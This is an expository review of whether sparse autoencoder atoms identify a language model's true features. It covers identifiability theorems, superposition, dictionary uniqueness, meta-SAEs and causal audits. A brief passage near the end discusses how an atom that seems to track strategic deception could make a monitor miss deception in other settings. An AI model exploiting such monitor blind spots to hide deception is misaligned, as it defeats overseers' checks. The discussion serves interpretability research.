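*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) derives this form from a model of classes. The factors lie on a sphere, and each class c has a centre v_c on it. Members of the class scatter around the centre with density proportional to exp(κv_c · z), where a larger κ means a tighter cluster. If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives p(c | z) ∝ exp(κv_c · z), which is the required form. A classifier that minimises the usual cross-entropy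 loss then recovers all the factors up to a linear map, even if the labels don't name the factors, provided the class centres point in enough different directions.

In simulations with 5 factors and 100 classes, a linear map from the learned representation explained 99.8% of the factors' variance. The share fell to 82% with 20 factors, and to 66% with 5 factors and clusters five times as tight. The theorem covers these cases too, so the lower figures reflect limited data or imperfect training.

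Reizinger and colleagues also trained networks to classify objects in standard image sets, then decoded other factors linearly from the last layer. For a convolutional network, correlations with the true values ranged from 0.71 to 0.99. The theorem can't fully explain these results, because one of the sets, dSprites, has only three shapes, and three classes can determine at most two linear measurements of the factors. The researchers could still decode size, horizontal position and vertical position, so something besides the labels must have preserved them. They could also decode position from the raw pixels, with a correlation of 0.92. On ImageNet photographs, they could decode most human-annotated properties better than chance, but those annotations are probably not the true factors.

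### Concepts as log probabilities

Many properties of text are discrete, such as its language or topic. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, model them as hidden variables that may influence one another and that a text may not fully reveal. Their theorem states that, under certain conditions,

f(x) ≈ Aℓ(x) + b,

where ℓ(x) lists log p(c | x) for every combination c of concept values. The last layer would then encode how likely each combination is given the text, rather than the concept values themselves. The list is extremely long, since 27 yes-or-no concepts have about 134 million combinations. A layer with a few thousand neurons can therefore hold only a small number of weighted sums of these log probabilities.

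One of the conditions is too strong. It concerns a set of tokens, one more than the layer has neurons, and requires that

|log p(c | x, yᵢ) − log p(c | x, y₀)| ≤ δ

for tokens yᵢ and y₀ in the set, with δ approaching zero. In this model, the next token depends on the context only through the concepts, so by Bayes' rule the difference inside the bars equals

log [p(yᵢ | c)/p(y₀ | c)] − log [p(yᵢ | x)/p(y₀ | x)].

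The first term does not depend on the context x, so only the second term can vary between contexts, by at most 2δ. Context therefore barely affects the tokens' relative probabilities. With the output weights fixed, these probabilities determine the activations, so the activations would hardly vary either. No useful language model behaves this way. Liu and colleagues say the condition applies only to relevant concept combinations, which might avoid the problem, but their formula covers all combinations.

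The experiments are also limited. For 27 concepts, such as a word's gender, the researchers took pairs of texts and compared the direction in which their activations differ to the weights of a classifier for that concept. Each direction matched its own concept's classifier much better than it matched the other classifiers. But they trained the classifiers on the same pairs, so some agreement was almost inevitable. They also trained four kinds of SAE on the final hidden layer of Pythia models. For every kind, the average correlation between a concept's estimated probability and its best-matching atom was below 0.8. Even if the layer encodes the concepts linearly, these SAEs did not isolate them cleanly.

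### When a layer is too narrow

Superposition is a problem for the three-step argument because Klindt and colleagues assume that h is invertible, but a layer probably has far fewer neurons than the world has factors. Under the spark condition, a linear map to fewer dimensions remains invertible on sparse factors, but someone would still have to prove that training produces a linear map when there are fewer neurons than factors.

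Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, show that the answer depends on what the labels require. They assume that a continuous, invertible function turns n factors into inputs and that the labels' log probabilities are linear in the factors, up to a shared constant. Let n′ be the number of independent linear measurements of the factors that affect the labels, and m the number of neurons. They consider two data models:

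- **Labels cause factors.** A person thinks of a digit and then draws it. Given the label, the factors are independent and follow exponential distributions, so they are never negative. All labels are equally common, and their distributions have equal entropy, a measure of spread. In this model the labels depend on all the factors, so n′ = n.
- **Factors cause labels.** An annotator looks at a scene and labels it. The factors may have any distribution, and the labels depend on them only through n′ measurements A*z, where n′ can be much smaller than n.

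If m is at least n′, every optimal network has h(z) = Az + ν(z), where ν(z) has no effect on the output layer's predictions and only the linear term Az does.

If m is less than n′, no network can match the true probabilities, because m neurons followed by a linear output layer cannot produce enough independent log ratios. Zhou and Klindt prove that the best network is then generally nonlinear. A linear map would send some nonzero factor vectors to zero, and the network would predict equal probabilities for all labels at those points. The true probabilities vary across those points, so small nonlinear changes to the activations would lower the loss. The only exception is a network whose output layer treats all labels alike, but it predicts equal probabilities everywhere, and another linear map does better.

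The proof requires factors that have positive density over a region of n-dimensional space. Exactly sparse factors do not meet this requirement because they lie on lower-dimensional subspaces, so the theorem does not cover narrow layers that have to represent sparse factors.

Each data model also has conditions for recovering individual factors. When labels cause factors and m = n, the factors can be recovered if activations are nonnegative, their average variance within classes is fixed, and the chosen optimum has the smallest average squared activation. The matrix A then has no negative entries. Any neuron that combines two factors adds a positive term to the average squared activation, so at the minimum each neuron represents one factor.

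Suppose that factors cause labels, m is at least n′, at most k factors are active at once, and A* satisfies the spark condition. The network's matrix A then has the same null space as A*, so it also satisfies the condition. An analyst who knows A can therefore recover the factors by finding the sparsest code.

### Twenty factors and eight measurements

Suppose a scene has 20 possible factors, at most two are active at a time, and the labels depend on eight random linear measurements of the factors. The measurement matrix A* has 8 rows and 20 columns, and any eight of its columns are linearly independent.

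With eight or more neurons, an optimal network preserves all eight measurements. Without sparsity, these measurements do not determine the factors, because a 12-dimensional space of changes to z leaves every measurement the same. If the factors are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best linear decoder explains 8/20, or 40%, of their variance.

Sparsity removes the ambiguity because every nonzero change in that 12-dimensional space affects at least nine factors. Applying one to a code with two active factors therefore leaves at least seven active. An analyst who knows A could find the two active factors by testing all 190 pairs, solving eight equations in two unknowns for each, because only the correct pair fits.

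In practice, the analyst has only the activations and must learn A as a dictionary. By Hillar and Sommer's theorem, 570 random data points, three for each pair of features, are enough to make the dictionary unique if the data contain no noise or other ignored activity.

A layer with six neurons could still store the factors unambiguously, because the spark condition requires only four dimensions for two active factors. But six neurons cannot carry all eight measurements that the labels require, so the theorem no longer guarantees a linear map.

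The factors must also affect the labels in sufficiently different ways. If a factor has no effect on the labels, its column in A* is zero and the network need not encode it. If two factors affect the labels in the same proportions, the measurements cannot distinguish them.

### Tests in simulations, networks and macaques

Zhou and Klindt tested sparse recovery with 16 factors, eight measurements and 64 classes.

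| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Sparse search with a known map | R² near 1 with one, two or three active factors |
| Linear decoder | R² of about 0.5, as 8/16 predicts |
| Dictionary learning with an unknown map | MCC of about 0.86 with one active factor, lower with two or three |

The last row is closest to an SAE's task. With only one active factor, a small amount of data determines the dictionary, so the imperfect score is probably due to the learning method. The encoder in this test was a linear map applied directly to the factors, so the test does not show whether a nonlinear network learns a linear map.

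A test of layer width used eight measurements and two to ten neurons. With fewer than eight neurons, a nonlinear encoder had a lower loss than a linear one. With eight or more, both came close to zero loss. The factors in this test were not sparse, so it does not answer the question the theorem leaves open.

Individual neurons recovered the factors slowly. With five factors and five neurons, only 3 of 10 runs reached an MCC of 0.90 within a million updates. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, all 10 did. Allowing negative activations lowered the average MCC only from 0.99 to 0.97, but making the factors negative 10% of the time lowered it to 0.77.

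The researchers tested on real data whether neurons that are easier to interpret are more likely to have a counterpart in another system. They scored interpretability automatically and measured each neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in the other system. The relationship was positive in all 12 comparisons among four vision models. It was weaker among three language models, which received single words without context. Recordings from 58 neurons in one macaque and 110 in another gave correlations of 0.135 and 0.158, neither statistically significant (p = 0.31 and 0.10). These comparisons measure agreement between systems, not whether either system recovered the true factors. The relationship might also arise because neurons that respond to simple properties are both easier to interpret and more common.

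### From the theorems to a language model

The theorems assume that training reaches the global optimum. A low loss is a weaker condition because the proofs use ratios of probabilities, which can be far off even when the loss is nearly optimal. If a token has a true probability of one in a million and the model assigns it one in ten thousand, the loss increases by only about 0.0001, but the token's log ratio with a common token changes by 4.6. Roeder and colleagues found that separately trained models come closer to a linear match with more data, larger networks and longer training. But two copies of Pythia-160M still differed noticeably after Nelson and colleagues applied the best linear map between them.

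The assumed form of the output probabilities also determines which quantities count as factors. If the log probabilities depend on the product of an object's size and brightness, the last layer has to encode that product. An SAE could recover the product perfectly without isolating either size or brightness. Marconato and colleagues point out that the form can't be exactly right for real text, because it gives every sequence a positive probability and some sequences never occur.

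A layer in superposition can have fewer neurons than factors, but it needs at least as many neurons as the number of measurements that the labels require. A 768-neuron layer could encode 4,096 sparse factors linearly if next-token log probabilities depended on at most 768 measurements of them. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens could require many more measurements. The theorem on effective complexity implies that if a 768-neuron model matched the distribution of text exactly, any wider model that also matched it would use at most 768 dimensions of its last layer to make predictions. None of these theorems shows that 768 measurements or dimensions are enough for text.

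The theorems describe the last layer, but researchers often train SAEs on middle layers. The computation after a middle layer is nonlinear, so it can undo a nonlinear distortion. For example, one layer could store the cube of each factor and the next could take cube roots, leaving the predictions unchanged. If the architecture permits both versions, then by the fibre criterion the predictions cannot establish that a middle layer encodes the factors linearly. A particular architecture might rule out such distortions, but that would need its own proof. Without one, evidence of linearity has to come from the middle layer itself. Marconato and colleagues cite work by Hernandez and others that found approximately linear relations between entities in the hidden layers of language models. That work supports linearity only for the relations they tested, not for all the factors an SAE might recover.

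## When atoms may be called the model's features

Suppose an SAE trained on a middle layer reconstructs the activations well, retraining recovers most of its atoms, and some atoms match known concepts. Researchers often call such atoms the network's own features. That can mean at least three things, and sparsity supports each to a different degree.

### Three meanings of "feature"

| Meaning | What a sparsity theorem adds | Further evidence needed |
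|---|---|---|
| A world factor that the network represents, such as whether a text is about law | If the layer encodes the factors linearly and few are active at a time, sparse coding can separate them | Evidence that the encoding is linear, and labels that link atoms to factors |
| A building block, meaning one of the directions whose sums make up the activations | If the activations are sparse enough sums in varied combinations, only one dictionary of that size generates them | Evidence that the activations are such sums, that the assumed size and sparsity are right, and that training found the dictionary |
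| A working variable, meaning a quantity that later layers use | A shorter list of directions to test | Interventions that change the quantity and have the predicted effect on behaviour |

A layer can represent a world factor that nothing uses. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Hänni and others on random one-layer networks with yes-or-no inputs. Without any training, the activations encode, for every pair of inputs, whether both are on. A linear map can recover each answer with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the layer's width.

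A building block can also have little effect on the output. In another case from the same survey, an SAE used 593 atoms for the direction along which the activations varied most. But replacing the values along that direction, at every token after the first, with values from other inputs did not change the network's behaviour. An SAE trained to preserve the network's output used only two atoms for that direction.

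A component with little variance can also have a large effect on the output. Gurnee and others (2026) split the direction for a concept into a part to which the output is sensitive and a remainder. The sensitive part held only 6 to 7% of the variance. When they swapped it for another concept's, that concept reached the top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. A large effect was likely because they had chosen the directions for their sensitivity. Still, an SAE could explain over 90% of the variance and miss most of what drives the output.

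### The theorems are conditional

The main argument against calling atoms the network's features is that the uniqueness theorems assume the activations are sparse sums of a particular kind. Under that assumption, they prove that only one dictionary generates the activations. They do not show that the assumption holds, or that the network computes with the terms of the sum.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a network represents three colours and three shapes, and every image contains one of each. A dictionary with six atoms, one for each colour and shape, needs two active atoms per image. A dictionary with nine atoms, one for each combination such as "blue square", needs only one, so a sparsity penalty favours the nine-atom dictionary.

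Suppose the six directions are perpendicular, every colour and shape has strength 1, and later layers read colour and shape separately. The nine colour-shape combinations are then unique, even though they are not working variables. No two of the nine data points lie on the same line through the origin, so any nine-atom dictionary that uses one atom per point must contain exactly these directions. The six atoms that the network does use are not unique, because adding the same vector to all three colour atoms and subtracting it from all three shape atoms leaves every sum unchanged.

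If the strengths of colour and shape vary independently, one atom per image is no longer enough for exact reconstruction, and with enough data the six atoms become the only six-atom solution. Uniqueness therefore holds relative to a number of atoms and a sparsity level, which the analyst has to choose because the theorem does not determine them.

A thought experiment from forum discussions makes the same point about a larger network, which draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers turn the request into fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length. The next thirty draw the animal from those numbers alone. An SAE on the later layers would probably find atoms for "giraffe" and "elephant", because one atom per drawing is sparser than fifty. With more atoms, it might find "fat giraffe". But the later layers no longer treat giraffes as a separate category. They would draw a unicorn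 equally well from suitable values of the fifty numbers, even if training had included no unicorns.

Defenders of SAEs answer that a language model is different because it performs a huge number of tasks but only a few at a time, so its variables are sparse even if all the variables for one task are active together. An SAE also has to divide its atoms among all the tasks, so it may not have a thousand available for animals and may represent them with the fifty numbers instead. This argument is plausible, but it makes correct recovery depend on having few enough atoms, and a larger dictionary could replace correct atoms with wrong ones.

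### What a good fit and stable atoms add

Defenders can also argue that the condition in the theorems is partly testable, because data without sparse structure would not have a good sparse reconstruction. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose an SAE on a 768-dimensional layer has 4,096 atoms, 40 of them active for each point. Any 40 atoms span a subspace that captures on average 40/768, or 5%, of the squared length of a random point. There are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ such subspaces, but a standard bound on random projections implies that even the best one for each point captures at most about 55%. An SAE that explains 85% of the variance on new text has therefore found some structure.

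The structure need not be sparse, though. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a few high-variance directions could account for most of the fit. A stricter control is Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance as the activations. Shi and colleagues report a related test by Gao and others, who measured how quickly the reconstruction error falls as the dictionary grows. If we ignore any error that remains however large the dictionary is, their exponents imply that doubling the number of atoms cuts the error by about 16% for GPT-2 small and 3% for Gaussian data of the same dimension. The activations therefore have some structure that the Gaussian data lack, and larger dictionaries capture more of it.

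This is evidence for building blocks of some kind, but it does not show which ones are right. Makelov and others, also cited in the survey, drew data from two round clusters in 100 dimensions. For most of the penalties they tried, a dictionary of 1,000 random atoms gave a better combination of error and sparsity than the best two-atom dictionary.

Agreement between training runs is evidence that a dictionary is unique, because runs would be unlikely to agree if many dictionaries were equally good. The evidence on agreement is mixed. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of the atoms in one 3,072-atom SAE had a close match in a second run, while Paulo and Belrose found 30% agreement for a much larger SAE, using a stricter count. Even perfect agreement would not show that the model uses the atoms, because every run on the animal-drawing network could return the same giraffe atom without the network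 using it.

### Dictionaries that are incomplete and atoms that divide

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning units that are unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller ones). They compared eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 atoms for one layer of GPT-2 small, and two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

Stitching tests whether an SAE is complete by adding an atom from a larger SAE to it. If the reconstruction error falls, the atom carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. In GPT-2, adding atoms whose closest match in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity below 0.7 mostly lowered the error.

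The 1,536-atom SAE had 657 such new atoms compared with the 768-atom SAE. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error exceeded the larger one's by 0.77 when this atom was active and by 0.48 otherwise.

The smaller SAE was therefore incomplete. That alone doesn't rule out a true dictionary of, say, 50,000 atoms, since any smaller SAE would have to leave some out. But new atoms appeared at every doubling from 768 to 12,288, so the comparison showed no natural stopping point in that range.

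To test whether atoms are divisible, the researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 atom directions in one GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 atoms, with about four active at a time. It split the atom for "Einstein" into pieces for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with E. Given only descriptions of an atom's pieces, a language model picked the matching atom out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

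The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the atoms. A typical atom therefore lies roughly 42 degrees from its reconstruction, which leaves room for a component that belongs to Einstein alone. A network might also use a direction as a single variable even if the direction can be divided. For example, it might place Einstein near other German scientists so that later layers can treat them alike, and still use Einstein as a unit when it recalls a birthplace. Shi and colleagues note that the meta-SAE analysis did not test activations or interventions. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, a forum post on the same method, also says that it does not claim to have found the true atoms, and that "Einstein" may sometimes be the better unit.

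The experiments are strong evidence against treating any one SAE as a final list of features. They don't show whether a correct list exists, and Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain about that.

### An audit of atoms that point the right way

Interventions can test whether the network uses an atom. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, did this in a toy network that compresses 32 features into eight dimensions and then rebuilds them. The network kept only 22 of the features. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 atoms on the compressed activations and matched each of the 22 features to the atom with the largest absolute cosine. He then presented each feature alone, removed the matched atom's contribution, and compared the effect on that feature's output with the average effect on the others.

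| Result in the reproducible rerun | 4 active atoms | 13 active atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Features matched with a cosine of at least 0.90 | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Matched atoms that were never active for their feature | 2 | 3 |
| Median effect on the matched feature, relative to the others | 134 | 68 |

The abstract gives a much higher figure, stating that up to 77% of features above the 0.90 bar had an atom with no causal effect. It comes from an earlier run with 13 active atoms, in which 17 of the 22 matched atoms had no effect. But SAEs with that setting had recovered only about 11% of the features, or two or three of the 22, so most of those 17 atoms cannot have scored above 0.90. Bal names only one that did, with a cosine of 0.92. Shi and colleagues repeat the 77% figure as though all 22 had scored above 0.90.

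The five silent atoms in the table had absolute cosines between 0.986 and 0.9998 with their features, but all five pointed in the opposite direction. The toy network had stored some features in pairs with opposite directions. An absolute cosine counts both directions as a match, but an atom whose coefficient cannot be negative represents only one. Atom 78, for example, was active every time feature 1 was present and never for feature 8, its opposite. If the SAE rebuilt feature 8 at all, it used other atoms, which the audit did not test. Keeping the sign of the cosine would avoid these false matches.

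The silent atoms still worked for steering. Forcing atom 78 to a negative value, which the SAE never does, raised feature 8's output 310 times as much as the others. An atom's direction can therefore control a feature that the atom's activity does not detect. Using an atom to monitor a feature requires testing when the atom is active, while steering with it requires testing the effect of changing it.

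Bal also examined a published SAE for GPT-2 small with 83 concepts, using short lists of example sentences. Only seven concepts had an atom with a cosine of at least 0.5, and one of those atoms was never active for its concept. Removing the typical atom of the seven changed its concept's own words only 1.6 times as much as other concepts' words. Seven atoms are too few for a reliable rate, but the effects were far less specific than in the toy network.

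### Which causal claims the evidence permits

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts such claims into levels, using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each level needs stronger evidence than the one before. The paper's running example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

- **Association.** The activations predict whether the model refuses. This permits the claim that one can decode refusal from the layer, but not that the model uses what the decoder reads.
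- **Intervention.** Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses. This permits a claim about the average effect on the kind of prompts tested.
- **Counterfactual.** For one particular prompt that the model answered, a specific change would have made it refuse. This permits a claim about that prompt, and extending it to others requires a model of the mechanism.

Under this scheme, an SAE with low error and few active atoms supports only an associational claim. The training objective may have several solutions of similar quality, so claiming that one is unique requires a theorem whose conditions the data meet. A description that predicts when an atom is active is also associational.

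Interventions also have limits. If changing a set of components changes the behaviour, the set is sufficient for that change, but another pathway might produce the same change. Similarly, a steering direction that reliably produces refusals may combine several concepts. In the animal-drawing network, adding the "giraffe" atom would produce a giraffe, but only because that atom moves all fifty numbers at once, so the result fits both descriptions of the network. To separate them, a researcher could change furriness alone, or try a combination that no known animal has, and check which description predicted the drawing.

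Counterfactuals about a single case are easier to obtain in a network than in medicine, because the researcher can rerun the same prompt with one change. The harder problem is deciding which change to the activations corresponds to a change in the concept, and what to hold fixed.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. They attribute this to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings. Verbs such as "encodes" often imply causation, which a decoding experiment cannot support.

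They also argue that identifiability concerns what the available evidence can determine, not which things exist. Two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, two descriptions of a network may agree on ordinary text and differ only under an intervention nobody has tried.

### Features that the weights reveal

All the tests so far depend on a choice of inputs. The forum post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features…* proposes instead that a model's features should be a property of its weights. In toy models of superposition, a researcher can see from the weights which directions carry features. By the proposed standard, a researcher should also be able to recognise a language model's features from its weights, without the full data set.

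Suppose a language model trains on text that excludes Wikipedia, and an SAE then trains on the model's activations for text that includes Wikipedia. The SAE may find an atom for Wikipedia's citation format, although the model had no occasion to learn that format. The atom would reflect a pattern in the SAE's data rather than a feature of the model. Training the SAE on activations for the model's own training text would not be enough to prevent this, since a concept can be common in that text without the model using it.

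In another example from the post, a model uses a variable for power dynamics, and deception in two strategy games happens to fall along one direction. An SAE trained on the model's play in those games learns an atom that seems to represent strategic deception. A monitor that relies on this atom would miss deception in other settings.

As a test, the post suggests giving a researcher five real SAE atoms and five invented directions with similar properties, and asking which are real. The researcher may study the weights and single prompts but not the data set. This could work if networks treat their own feature directions differently from other directions, as some toy models of computation in superposition do by suppressing small errors around them. In the animal-drawing network, however, the later weights would respond to size and furriness, and nothing in them would single out "giraffe".

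The post reports no results for this test, which may be hard to pass even for correct atoms. A layer's weights act on sums of many features through nonlinear functions, so identifying a feature's role may require looking at the activations that normally occur as well as the weights. Failure would therefore be only weak evidence against an atom, but a pass would strongly support the claim that the atom does not merely reflect the SAE's data.

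### Realism, consistency and pragmatism

Researchers draw different conclusions from these difficulties. Realists hold that a network has a definite set of features and that the purpose of a dictionary is to find them. According to Leask and colleagues, Bricken and others (2023) conjectured that a large enough SAE might identify a set of "true features". The forum post shares the realist aim but expresses doubt that SAEs achieve it.

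Song and colleagues want researchers to prioritize consistency between training runs and make it a standard requirement. Researchers can measure this consistency without knowing the true features. Joshi and colleagues argue more broadly that a claim should hold across every explanation that fits the evidence, including evidence from interventions.

Pragmatists judge a dictionary by what it helps people do. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing an SAE's size to suit the task. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and others (2025) propose measuring progress by success on test tasks chosen because they advance a larger goal.

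Joshi and colleagues object that success on a test task is evidence about the goal only if it rules out explanations of that success that would not carry over to the goal. They cite classifiers built on SAE codes, which lost accuracy when the data changed. A pragmatist can respond by testing under more varied conditions, which works when failures are easy to see and do little harm. It works less well for a monitor meant to catch rare deception, because there may be few real cases to test on, so it matters in practice which variable the model uses.

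How much identifiability a user needs also depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues estimate that classification needs the factors only up to a linear map with a constant shift, steering may need only the right group of directions, and editing a single fact needs individual factors. On this view, someone who only wants to classify texts has little reason to ask whether each atom is real.

### A worked judgement on 4,096 atoms

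Suppose an SAE describes a 768-dimensional middle layer with 4,096 atoms, 40 of them active per input. One atom seems to respond to legal text. The numbers below are invented, but each stage uses a test that a research group could run.

| Evidence | Strongest sentence it permits |
|---|---|
| The SAE explains 86% of the variance on new text. An SAE trained on Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance explains 64%. | "A sparse dictionary describes these activations well, and they have structure beyond their variances and correlations." |
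| With the SAE's reconstruction in place of the layer, the network predicts text almost as well as before. | "The dictionary keeps most of what the later layers need for ordinary text." |
| The legal atom returns in four retrained SAEs with a cosine above 0.95. | "With these settings, training reliably finds this direction." |
| An SAE with 16,384 atoms has separate atoms for contracts, statutes and court rulings instead. | "The direction is reproducible at this size, and a larger dictionary divides it." |
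| The atom is active on 90% of legal passages and 2% of others, clearly better than the best atom in an SAE with random directions. | "This atom detects legal text in data like these." |
| Removing the atom's contribution lowers the probability of legal terms 12 times as much as that of medical or financial terms. | "On the tested prompts, this atom's contribution makes legal wording more likely." |
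| Adding the atom to casual messages brings in legal topics without making the tone formal. The researchers predicted this, while a rival account in which the atom mixes law with formality predicted a formal tone. | "In the tested contexts, later layers use a variable for legal topics, and this atom's direction carries it." |

The uniqueness theorems add no support for these sentences, because the theorems require near-exact reconstruction and this SAE leaves 14% of the variance unexplained. The theorems are still useful for choosing tests, such as checking that legal topics and formal tone sometimes occur separately in the SAE's training data.

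After the last test in the table, it is reasonable to call the legal atom a feature of the model in the sense of a working variable. The evidence would still concern only one atom, and probably a favourable one, since researchers tend to choose atoms that look clear. To judge the dictionary, they could draw 100 atoms at random and put each through the same tests. If 70 passed, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 60% to 78%, or roughly 2,500 to 3,200 of the 4,096 atoms. Researchers could then claim, at most, that most atoms in this dictionary correspond to variables that the network uses in the tested contexts.

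Calling the dictionary "the model's features" would also require evidence that little is missing. Stitching in atoms from larger SAEs should no longer lower the error, and the unexplained 14% should have almost no effect on the output, even on rare kinds of text. But the 16,384-atom SAE's atoms for contracts, statutes and court rulings might pass the same tests. The network could use both the general variable and the specific ones, in which case neither dictionary would be complete.
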